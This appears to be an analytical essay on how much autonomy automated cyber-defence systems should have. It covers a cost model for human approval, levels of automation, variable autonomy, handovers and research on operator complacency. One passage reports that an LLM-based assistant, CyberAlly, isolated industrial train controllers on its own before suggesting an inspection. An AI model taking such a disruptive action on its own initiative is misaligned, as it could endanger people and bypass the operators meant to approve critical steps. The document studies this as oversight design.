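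*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, directly challenges the speed argument. The post notes that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared, and that fast attacks are much older than that. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. The post also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a deliberately weak and undefended network in only three of ten attempts.

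That test result is out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have since solved the institute's hardest hacking range, which has no planted flaw. The historical point is better, but it hardly helps the case for human approval, because SQL Slammer used no AI and still nobody could have approved a response quickly enough to stop it.

MalwareTech is most persuasive on where defenders lose time. Software or an analyst raises an alert, somebody checks it, somebody declares an incident, other departments discuss the response, and someone carries it out. This can take days. The whole sequence has to fit within the 29 minutes, so even if an AI analyst finishes its part in a millisecond, the response will still be too late if the remaining steps take half an hour. AI analysts also take much longer than a millisecond. MalwareTech estimates that a leading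 language model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to work through attack data as long as the post, so it could be too slow to stop CrowdStrike's fastest intruder, who took 27 seconds.

The post's remedy is to let ordinary security software, without any AI, immediately isolate a machine and lock its user's account whenever it raises a type of alert that is rarely false. So even a firm critic of talk about "machine speed" wants some actions taken without human approval. The speed premise holds for worms and ransomware, whether or not AI is involved, but not for spies who work slowly.

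### Scarce people and unreachable people

The shortage of staff is a clearer argument for automating searching and sorting than for removing human approval. Woollacott (2026), in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, reports that security teams spend most of their time on triage and on gathering data by hand. Approving a response is a separate and much smaller job. A team that can't read 3,000 alerts a day may have no trouble answering ten requests to isolate a server if the system has already collected the evidence.

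Timing is a bigger problem than headcount. THISDAY reports that Sophos found criminals deployed 88 per cent of ransomware outside working hours, and about a fifth of SOCs do not run day and night. In those organisations, approval at night means waking someone, who then has to find a laptop, sign in and understand the problem before approving anything.

Kott's point about communications applies to companies too. If a system may act only after a person agrees, an attacker can block the action by cutting the channel between them. The energy company could send requests over a separate telephone network, or decide beforehand what the system should do when no answer comes. A vehicle on a battlefield may have neither a second channel nor a person at the other end. The second premise is close to decisive for the vehicle, but for a company with a night shift it mainly supports requesting approval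 less often.

### The cost of a wrong action

The third premise is that waiting does more harm than a wrong action. This is plainly true for some attacks. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now go after back-ups and the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines, to make recovery impossible. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports that attackers locked files in 78 per cent of extortion cases in 2025, down from more than 90 per cent in earlier years, because they increasingly threaten to publish stolen data instead. A company can restore locked files from a good back-up, but it cannot make stolen data secret again. MalwareTech points out that a wrongly isolated laptop, by contrast, can go back on the network.

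Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, disagrees with the premise as a general rule. His *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026) opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the argument that follows.

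An attacker's software usually gets a clear signal of success, such as whether the exploit worked or whether the malware contacted its owner. Automated tools do well with such signals because they can retry until an attempt works. Defenders often get no such signal. If the energy company's system isolates a file server and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one.

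TNO's comparison with chess does not hold for learning from past decisions. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that chess is easier to automate because its rules are fixed, whereas in cyber security the board and the rules keep changing. But each chess game also has a clear result, so a program can learn from millions of games which moves lead to a win. A security system has far fewer real attacks to learn from, and for many of its past decisions nobody established the right answer.

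Chismon also argues that mistakes can do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker's mistake may only mean that the attack fails. Defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a faulty patch can take down staff's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Some board members, he writes, would see little difference between this and a successful attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, because mistakes can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure.

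The argument is more credible because Chismon's agency is building Cyber Shield and has strong reason to want autonomous defence to succeed. He does not reject autonomous defence, but he regards its safety as an unsolved research problem. According to Martin, he recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports. The post gives five factors for judging the risk of automating an action.

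Requiring a person to approve literally "each action" is impractical, though. The Illinois supercomputing centre's router has blocked addresses without approval since 2020, and a person who weighed every block would have little time for anything else. Chismon's reasons are strongest where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, and weaken as mistakes become less harmful and easier to undo. Kott, on the other side of the debate, accepts a similar trade-off. He writes that an agent may harm a friendly computer, and that its designers must balance this risk against the losses if the agent does nothing. Chismon and Kott differ less about the principle than about how often the balance favours acting at once.

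### How often the machine is right

The base-rate problem that tires analysts becomes more serious when a system acts on its own alerts. Suppose the energy company's system examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. It detects 99 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, it will raise:

- 9.9 correct alerts (99 per cent of 10)
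- about 1,000 false alerts (0.1 per cent of 999,990)

Only 9.9 of roughly 1,010 alerts, or about 1 per cent, are real. If the system acted on all of them, about 99 of every 100 actions would affect a harmless machine or account. Raising the detection rate would barely change this, because a system that caught all ten malicious events would still raise 1,000 false alerts.

For nine in ten alerts to be real, the system could raise only about one false alert a day, or one per million harmless events, roughly 900 times fewer than in the example. Bosch and colleagues wrote that false positives must fall to near zero before people leave the loop, but they gave no figure. On this arithmetic, a rate of 0.1 per cent seems far too high to count as near zero for a system that examines a million events a day.

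A second detector can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. Suppose one that is just as accurate examines the 1,010 alerts and discards those it classifies as harmless. It keeps about 9.8 of the real ones and one of the false ones, so roughly 91 per cent of the remaining alerts are real. But this works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. An engineer who signs in from a hotel at four in the morning to adjust a pump could trigger separate detectors for location, working hours and industrial equipment. All three would be wrong for the same reason, because none has a record of the work. Since legitimate activity causes so many false alerts, designers can't count on independent errors.

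Accuracy also varies by type of alert. MalwareTech gives the example of software that copies passwords from a computer's memory, something ordinary employees almost never do by accident. An alert about that deserves much more trust than one about an unusual sign-in. Time pressure may also reduce accuracy. Kott writes that an agent with no time to compare plans may have to fall back on simple rules that link a condition directly to an action. It would then use its crudest methods against the fastest attacks, which are the main reason for having it.

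The lack of a success signal, which Chismon describes, makes all of this harder to measure. To know how often its system is right, the company has to check afterwards whether each alert was real. A person can do that for the machines the system isolated, but nobody will examine most of the events it ignored. The fourth premise may well be true of some alerts in some networks, but few organisations have the records to prove it.

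### When approval is worth the wait

The premises are true of some actions and false of others, so the question is which actions should wait for approval. A simple model with seven quantities can compare acting at once with asking first. The values below are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the attack is real | 0.9 |
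| q | Share of false positives that the reviewer stops | 0.6 |
| r | Share of real attacks for which the reviewer wrongly refuses action | 0.05 |
| D | Damage per minute while a real attack continues | €2,000 |
| τ | Delay before the reviewer answers, in minutes | 15 |
| L | Loss if the reviewer refuses and the attack runs its course | €500,000 |
| C | Cost of containing something harmless | Depends on the action |

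If the system acts at once, the organization loses money only when the alert is false. The expected cost is (1 − p)C, the chance of a false alert times the cost of a wrong containment. The model assumes that containment stops a real attack immediately, so the attack costs nothing further.

If the system asks first, the reviewer stops a share q of the wrong containments, and the rest cost (1 − p)(1 − q)C. In a real attack, the company loses Dτ during the wait if the reviewer agrees to containment and L if the reviewer refuses, which adds p[(1 − r)Dτ + rL] to the cost.

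Asking first is cheaper when the savings exceed the added losses:

**(1 − p)qC > p[(1 − r)Dτ + rL]**

The left side is the expected loss that a reviewer prevents by stopping mistakes. The right side is the expected loss that the reviewer causes through delays and wrong refusals.

With the example values, the wait costs 0.95 × €2,000 × 15 = €28,500 and wrong refusals cost 0.05 × €500,000 = €25,000. Multiplying their sum, €53,500, by 0.9 gives €48,150. On the left side, (1 − p)q is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Dividing €48,150 by 0.06 gives a break-even C of about €800,000. The system should act at once if a wrong containment would cost less than that, and ask first if it would cost more.

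Isolating a laptop by mistake might cost €1,000 in lost work and technical support, so the system should do it at once. Cutting the plant link by mistake could interrupt the energy supply and cost, say, €5 million, so the system should ask first. The plant decision is close, however, because an attacker who reaches the machinery can do more damage than one who locks office files. If L is also €5 million, the break-even rises to about €4.2 million, so asking is still right, but by a small margin.

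The result depends heavily on some of the inputs. Each row below changes one condition and leaves everything else as in the original example.

| Change | Break-even C |
|---|---|
| None | €800,000 |
| The alert has had no second check (p = 0.01) | €900 |
| The system is almost certain (p = 0.99) | €8.8 million |
| The reviewer answers instantly (τ = 0) | €375,000 |
| The reviewer stops only one false positive in ten (q = 0.1) | €4.8 million |
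| Waiting costs as much as refusing (Dτ = L) | €7.5 million |

Accuracy matters most over this range. With a raw alert from the base-rate example, even isolating a laptop at a cost of €1,000 should wait for a check, but at 90 per cent certainty it clearly should not. Speed also matters, because if the attacker finishes before the reviewer answers, approval is worthwhile only for extremely expensive actions. Even if reviewers answered instantly, nearly half the cost of approval in the original example would remain, because it comes from reviewers who wrongly refuse. A reviewer who approves everything stops no mistakes, so q is zero and asking for approval is never worthwhile. How often real reviewers wrongly refuse or wrongly approve has to be measured in experiments on people who supervise automation.

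The model assumes that containment works at once, which favours automatic action. If containment worked only half the time because the attacker had already moved to another machine, waiting for approval would do less harm, and the break-even would fall to about €400,000. Leaving out the reviewer's working time favours approval. The model also treats each action separately, although a thousand wrongly isolated laptops could shut a company down.

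The energy company can use different policies for different actions during the same attack. Its system can reset the stolen account and isolate the laptop at once, then ask a person about the plant link. If those two cheap steps cut the damage during the wait from €2,000 to €500 a minute, the break-even falls from about €800,000 to about €480,000, and the company can seek human approval for more of the remaining decisions.

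## Dividing the work between people and machines

Function allocation is the engineering term for dividing work between people and machines. For example, an energy company might let its security system reset accounts but leave the decision about the plant link to a person. In the 1950s, engineers began by asking whether people or machines do each task better. They later asked how much of each task the machine should do.

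### From lists to levels

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a report on air traffic control that listed the strengths of people and machines. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, generalising from particular cases and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it.

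Fitts compared people with the machines of his day, and part of his list of human strengths is out of date. A SIEM holds more records than any analyst could remember, and detection software finds patterns in network traffic that a person would never notice. Improvisation has lasted better as a human strength. For example, an operator who wonders whether a repair is under way can phone the plant, even if no database records repairs.

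The lists also concentrate on sensing, moving and reasoning within a specialism, and neglect the skills of working with other people, as Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill point out in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*. Their example of Mars rovers suggests that the lists miss the effect of delay too. A radio signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover in real time. Drivers send it a destination, and it has to find its own way around obstacles, whether or not a person would steer better. Scientists on Earth still choose which rocks it examines. The same reasoning applies to a security system when its operators are asleep and can't respond in time.

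In a 1978 report on undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the division of work between people and machines as a scale of ten levels, rather than treating it as a choice between the two. The table applies a later version of the scale to the energy company's file server.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the operator decides and acts alone |
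| 2 | Lists all the possible responses |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends isolating the server |
| 5 | Isolates the server if the operator approves |
| 6 | Announces the isolation and gives the operator a limited time to veto it |
| 7 | Isolates the server, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Isolates the server, and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Isolates the server, and informs the operator only if its program finds a reason to |
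| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator |

For a security system, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, which is also the boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. If the operator does not respond, the system takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 8 upwards, operators who do not ask may never learn that the system itself took the server offline.

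A single automation level for a whole system doesn't show which tasks are automated. One system might gather all the evidence and leave the decision to a person, while another relies on people for evidence and then acts alone. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages closely match the four steps of the MAPE-K loop. For the plant link, the company could automate the first two stages almost fully, have the system only recommend an action at the third, and let software cut the link within a second of a person giving the order.

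Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each setting first by its effect on people, including their workload and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the harm a bad outcome would do. They were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than risky decisions. But a low level of automation at the third stage, decision-making, protects the company less than it seems to if the second stage, analysis, is highly automated. An operator with full authority over every response cannot respond to an alert that the analysis stage has already discarded. The triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often discarded real alerts.

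### New work for people

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the whole approach in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that lists and levels rest on the false assumption that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In practice, people adapt to the machine, and the job itself changes. Automation creates new tasks, which demand new knowledge and allow new kinds of error.

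If the energy company automates triage, its analysts no longer have to read every alert, but they do have to sample the alerts the system closed, adjust its thresholds, work out why it isolated a laptop and explain that to the laptop's owner. Someone at the plant also has to record every repair in a form the system can read, which nobody needed to do when an analyst could ask about repairs. A plan that counted only the hours saved on reading alerts would leave out this added work.

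Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation will get along together, rather than who does what. That is good advice, but it does not settle whether the system should need approval to cut the plant link, and somebody still has to configure that. Their objection also applies less to the 2000 model than to Fitts's lists, because the model's first test of any level of automation is its effect on people. The company can use levels for a first draft, provided it then works out what new tasks each level creates and who will do them at night.

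### Five factors for judging an action

For that first draft, the company needs a way to compare actions. It can use the five factors in Chismon's post for the NCSC, which Martin lists as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

Reach is the number of machines and people that an action affects, and impact is the harm it does to them if it is wrong. Criticality is how much the business or the public depends on the affected system. Predictability is how well anyone can foresee what the action will do, and reversibility is how quickly and completely someone can undo it. Impact and criticality overlap but can differ, since a wrong action might slow a vital system only slightly or wipe out a system that nobody needs.

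Heaton (2026) writes in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that the agency considers it safe to start automating with tools that advise a person, on a limited set of systems, where mistakes are easy to undo. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several governments, similarly describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as suitable for AI agents. Resetting an account is repetitive and well defined, but it goes beyond advising a person.

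The ratings below are estimates for the fictional energy company, and the loop positions follow from them and from the cost of delay.

| Response | Reach | Impact if wrong | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility | Loop position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the account | One employee | Minutes lost | Low | High | Minutes | Out of the loop |
| Isolate a laptop | One machine | Hours lost | Low | High | Minutes | On the loop, informed afterwards |
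| Isolate a file server | Several departments | Up to a day's work lost | Medium | Medium: other programs may need the files | Minutes to reconnect, longer to repair interrupted jobs | On the loop, with two minutes to veto |
| Cut the plant link | The plant and perhaps its customers | Supply may fail | Very high | Low: depends on load, weather and repairs | Minutes for the link, but nobody can undo a blackout | In the loop |

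The file server is the hardest case. Its reach and uncertain side effects suggest asking a person first, but the five factors don't measure how likely the attack is to be real or what a delay would cost. The approval formula in the previous section includes both. By that formula, acting at once is better here, because a day without documents probably costs less than the break-even of about €800,000. A short veto period is a reasonable compromise, because an operator on duty can stop a mistake but the response still goes ahead if the operator is asleep. At €2,000 of damage a minute, a two-minute veto period costs €4,000 in a real attack, compared with €30,000 for a 15-minute wait.

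The ratings also depend on the target. Resetting an ordinary employee's account is harmless, but resetting one that a nightly back-up program uses may stop the back-ups without anyone noticing. A laptop in the plant's control room is more critical than one in the marketing department. The company therefore has to rate each action together with its target, and it can do so only if its inventory records what each account and machine is for.

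*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) proposes three levels of autonomy (assisted, augmented and autonomous) and lets organisations move up as their security practices mature. Malatji acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme in a live environment. Maturity is a sensible upper limit on autonomy, because a company without an accurate inventory has no basis for its ratings. But even a very mature company has good reasons to require human approval before a system cuts off a power plant.

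### Autonomy that grows with trust

A company may also want to give its system more freedom as the system proves reliable. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for doing this, inspired by the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | Autonomy score | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
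| 0 | About 0 | Analysts read the logs and respond by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | The AI ranks alerts and recommends steps, and analysts decide |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | The AI prepares responses and waits for approval of critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | The AI carries out defined tasks, while analysts supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | The AI runs nearly everything, while analysts set policy and audit it |

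Their formula for the autonomy score A is:

**A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)**

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of complexity and risk. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed so far and how certain it is. Complexity and risk reduce autonomy, and trust offsets part of the reduction.

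Suppose the company sets both weights to 0.5 and rates the plant link at 0.8 for complexity and 1 for risk, which gives a weighted sum of 0.9. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, which is level 2, so a person has to approve. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy becomes 0.91, which is level 4, and people only audit the decision afterwards. With perfect trust, autonomy is always 1, however dangerous the action. This conflicts with the framework's own principle that people should keep control of critical decisions such as company-wide containment.

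The formula has the opposite problem with easy tasks. An account reset with a complexity of 0.2 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.85 even when trust is zero, so a system with no track record would start above level 3. A company that uses the formula should set a maximum level for each action, perhaps based on the NCSC's five factors, and require a minimum track record before the system acts at all.

Mohsin and colleagues want autonomy to increase gradually. A new malware detector, for example, would only monitor at first and take an active role once analysts had confirmed its accuracy. They rate the trust that each task requires only as high, medium or low, so a SOC has to decide how much evidence is enough. A system needs about 300 correct decisions in a row before a company can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, assuming that the decisions are independent and conditions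 stay the same. That takes a month with ten account resets a day, but 300 years with one decision about the plant link each year. Exercises can supply more cases, but only of attacks that someone has thought of. A good record with phishing emails is little help in judging decisions about the plant, where the mistakes that matter involve repairs and power supply.

The framework also defines human involvement as 1 − A, so every gain in autonomy reduces the human share by the same amount. Dekker and Woods rejected this assumption, and the framework's own trial supports them, because analysts had to learn how to phrase questions to the AI, tune its alert thresholds and reverse its mistaken blocks.

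The trial took place in a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. Four attackers faced ten defenders, who worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The attackers falsified readings from depth sensors in a shipping channel, tampered with a conveyor belt for iron ore and tried to disrupt driverless trains. At first CyberAlly gave advice, and analysts checked everything it produced. Later it prepared responses for approval, and by the end it handled some routine tasks under supervision. Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

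These large improvements are weak evidence for gradual autonomy. The study describes no comparison group that worked without CyberAlly, or with CyberAlly fixed at one level of autonomy. The defenders may have become faster through practice, and CyberAlly had learned from data from the same series of exercises. The results also don't include the number of attacks CyberAlly missed. At one point, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers in the train system before it suggested a wider inspection. That is harmless in a simulation, but at a real port the controllers might have been isolated while a loaded train was moving.

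### Variable autonomy

CyberAlly's freedom increased over a series of exercises. With variable autonomy, it could also be reduced within minutes during an attack. Leila Methnani, Andrea Aler Tubella, Virginia Dignum and Andreas Theodorou argued for variable autonomy in *Let Me Take Over* (2021). They said that a person's presence alone does not amount to oversight, and that adjustable levels of autonomy could support accountability, responsibility and transparency together. Bosch and colleagues adopted the proposal for Athena, but do not work out who would change the level, when, or how control would pass between person and machine.

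Researchers distinguish adaptable automation, where a person changes the level of automation, from adaptive automation, where the system changes it. A busy operator may forget to change the level, while a system that can raise its own level can remove the need for approval just when its judgement is wrong. A company could therefore let the system lower its own level but allow only named people to raise it. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 similarly recommends naming the people or groups responsible for an agent's activity in higher-risk uses.

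Lowering the level is not always safe, though. If the system becomes unsure during a ransomware attack at night and drops to level 5, it will wait for approval from someone who is asleep. An attacker who knows the rule could also confuse the system on purpose. The company should therefore lower the level only for particular actions, such as cutting the plant link, and let the system continue to reset accounts.

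Plant staff could lower the level of autonomy for the link whenever a repair begins, and the system could lower it when its sensors give conflicting readings or its inventory is out of date. The level could also depend on the time of day. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests experimenting with agents during office hours, when more people can watch them, and extending their work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That is prudent, but Sophos found that criminals deploy most ransomware outside working hours, when the company would have the least automatic protection. The company could extend the hours for account resets first, since a wrong reset does little damage.

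Workload is a more dangerous trigger for changing the level of autonomy. Mohsin and colleagues suggest shifting work to the AI as analysts get busier or incidents become more sophisticated, but their formula lowers autonomy as complexity rises. This conflict matters during an attack, when analysts are usually busy and the incident is complex. A workload trigger also gives attackers some control over the level of autonomy. They could set off thousands of harmless alerts to make the system act alone, then trick it into isolating a server that the company needs.

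If the system asks for approval whenever its confidence falls below 90 per cent and acts alone whenever it rises above that, small fluctuations will switch it between the two modes so often that the operator will not know whether it is acting alone or waiting for approval. Engineers solve the same problem in thermostats by using two thresholds. The company could require approval below 85 per cent and restore autonomy only above 95 per cent, after a minimum time and with a named person's agreement.

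Turner also mentions that an agent built on a language model may compress its record of earlier instructions during long tasks, and important constraints can disappear. If an operator types "leave the plant link alone until six" early in an attack, the agent may have lost the instruction by five. The NCSC advises repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls. In this example, the company should lower the agent's level by withdrawing its access to the link.

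### A handover in mid-attack

At 04:00, the system detects a stolen password, resets the account and isolates a laptop. At 04:08 it finds suspicious traffic heading for the plant. It needs approval to cut the link to the plant, so it calls the on-duty operator at home, who answers at 04:11 and has signed in by 04:16. The operator finishes reading what the system has found and done at 04:22, then calls the control room and learns at 04:27 that an engineer is using the link to repair a pump remotely. At 04:28 the operator decides whether to cut the link.

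This operator worked quickly, but the decision came 20 minutes after the request. That is most of the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports, and this attacker had already been inside for a while before 04:08. The operator also had six minutes to understand the whole attack, with no prior knowledge of it, from the system's own account. If the system had mistaken the engineer for an intruder, its summary would have been wrong but convincing. The only independent check was the call to the control room, which came last.

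The company could save most of that time by having the system ask someone else. Control room staff are awake all night and know about the repair, although they know little about cyber attacks. At 04:08 the system could ask them whether anyone was using the link and for what. They might answer within two minutes, while the operator was still looking for a laptop. Caldwell and colleagues describe teams in which nobody has all the relevant information, so performance depends on asking the person who can answer each question. The company therefore has to divide work carefully among its people as well as between people and machines.

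The default for when nobody answers the system also has to be chosen beforehand. At level 5 the link stays open, and an attacker may reach the machinery. At level 6 the system cuts the link, perhaps during a repair. Neither default is always right, so plant staff could set it at the start of each shift, when they know the load, the weather and the work in progress.

A clear handover needs a definite moment when responsibility passes from the system to the operator. Until the operator explicitly accepts control, the system should continue with the minor steps it may take alone, such as resetting accounts. If it stops as soon as it sends the request, nobody is defending the network until the operator accepts, which could be 20 minutes later. Once the operator accepts, the system has to report which actions are complete, which are still running and which it would have taken next. The operator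 needs to know about running actions because an isolation command sent at 04:10 may take effect at 04:17, after the operator has decided against it.

The operator also has to hand control back to the system. Suppose the operator reconnects the file server at 04:40 because the control room needs a document from it, then returns full control to the system at 05:00. If the system has no record of the operator's reason, it may isolate the server again. This handover therefore needs a briefing too, and an operator who is tired after a difficult night is likely to keep it short.

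### Subsystems set to different levels

These arrangements assume one system with one setting for each action, but the energy company has several subsystems from different suppliers, each with its own level. How these levels combine depends on how the subsystems are connected.

If one subsystem needs the output of another, the slowest one limits how quickly the system can respond. Detection, analysis and planning may all run without people, but if the last subsystem needs approval, the response waits until a person gives it. If several subsystems can each produce the same result, the one with the most autonomy determines how much control people have. For example, an operator may refuse to cut the link to a plant, but a second later an automatic firewall may block the address of an engineer using it, which disconnects the engineer even though the link is still open.

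Companies usually set autonomy separately for each product, because each has its own settings page. To control a particular result, they need to identify every product that can cause it. If the energy company wanted to control whether the plant loses remote support, it would list every subsystem that can cut that support off, including the firewall, the sign-in service and the network supplier's software, and set them all to ask a person before acting. The list would need an owner and a check after every update.

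Defences with different levels of autonomy can also block each other. The operator who signs in from home at 04:16 immediately opens the controls for the plant link. The sign-in service locks accounts automatically when their activity looks suspicious, and it may well lock this one. The security system would then be waiting for approval from someone who cannot sign in. Exempting operators' accounts would prevent this, but it would also make those accounts the best ones to steal. A safer solution is a second way to approve, such as a telephone call to a colleague with a separate account. The company can arrange this without waiting for the cloud provider that runs the sign-in service.

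## What supervising automation does to operators

An operator whose account is locked can telephone a colleague, but the colleague must also be able to judge the attack. People who supervise a capable system for months get little practice at this. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same problem in pilots and plant operators for more than forty years. TNO called human control a critical design factor but left out the argument for it, which these findings provide.

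### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic paper on how automation affects operators. It starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with them. Operators also get every task the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks add up to a sensible job. In a SOC, the system would handle the stolen passwords and leave people to decide about the plant link.

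The operators now have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes how a practised operator moves an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth actions. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from the last correction. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

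Operators' knowledge of how a plant behaves also fades, and they build it mainly by applying it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Security analysts learn what the finance department normally does at the end of the month by investigating many strange sign-ins, so a recruit who joins after the system has taken over triage may never learn it.

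Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The energy company's on-duty operator, woken by a telephone call during an attack, had six minutes to read what the system had found.

Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, companies buy automation because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable,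 and Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training because they rarely need help. A company that buys an autonomous system to save on staff has probably budgeted for less training.

Bainbridge was writing about factories, with some examples from aircraft. Her point about manual skill matters little in a SOC, where analysts search records and read commands. Her point about knowledge applies well, and attackers may make the problem more serious because they deliberately do things that operators have not seen before. Supporters of autonomy could accept the limit she sets. When a failure unfolds within seconds, she writes, the response has to be automatic, and if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.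 By that standard, an operator who can take over is not a safeguard against an intruder who moves on in 27 seconds.

### Four effects with the same result

The picture of the process that Bainbridge described is close to what Mica Endsley, an American engineer, later called situation awareness. Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator at the energy company reaches the first level by noticing that someone is using the plant link from a hotel, the second by understanding that this is an engineer repairing a pump, and the third by foreseeing that disconnecting the engineer would leave the pump with half of its new settings.

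Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish between loss of situation awareness, complacency, and skill decay. Automation bias is a fourth effect. Any of the four can cause an operator to miss the same attack, but a company would detect each effect in a different way.

| Effect | What happens to the operator | Example at the energy company | How to detect it |
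|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation awareness | Has no current picture of events | Does not know that a repair is under way | Pause an exercise and ask what is happening |
| Complacency | Stops checking, because the system is usually right | No longer opens the alerts that the system closed | Record which evidence operators look at |
| Automation bias | Follows the system's advice or silence instead of the evidence | Approves isolating a server although the records show a routine back-up | Give wrong advice in an exercise |
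| Loss of skill | Can no longer do the work unaided | Cannot trace an intruder while the system is down | Run an exercise without the system |

Distinguishing skill loss from complacency matters most when a company chooses a remedy, because practice at tracing intruders by hand restores skill but does not make a complacent analyst open more alerts.

Complacency and automation bias are the hardest pair to tell apart, because an operator who relies on a silent system shows both. Kaber and Endsley cite a Northwest Airlines jet that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on a warning system that should have detected the error, but it had failed, and they did not check the settings by hand. All but one person on board died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blames automation bias for harms ranging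 from false legal accusations to deaths.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is too late to fix. Kaber and Endsley describe an airliner whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Security software that keeps restarting a service under attack could hide the attack from a SOC in the same way.

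### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people cope when they have to take over from automation. Volunteers did a navigation task with an expert system, which left some of them more control than others, and then the system failed. Volunteers with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Automation had left the volunteers' perception of the facts mostly intact, but they understood less of what the facts meant. This is a problem for a SOC, because an operator may know about every alert on the screen and still not understand what the attacker is doing.

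Endsley and Kaber then compared ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, in four trials of ten minutes. In two trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the display and asked the students what was happening. In normal conditions, people did best when the computer carried out the actions they had chosen, but this help made their recovery from failures worse. Situation awareness was higher when the computer chose the options. Automation therefore does not always reduce awareness, and its effect depends on which part of the job it takes over.

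Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in 2014. They ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely the ranking matched the results. Their measure runs from −1, where the result always falls as automation increases, to +1, where it always rises. A negative figure is therefore undesirable for performance and awareness but desirable for workload.

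| Result | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

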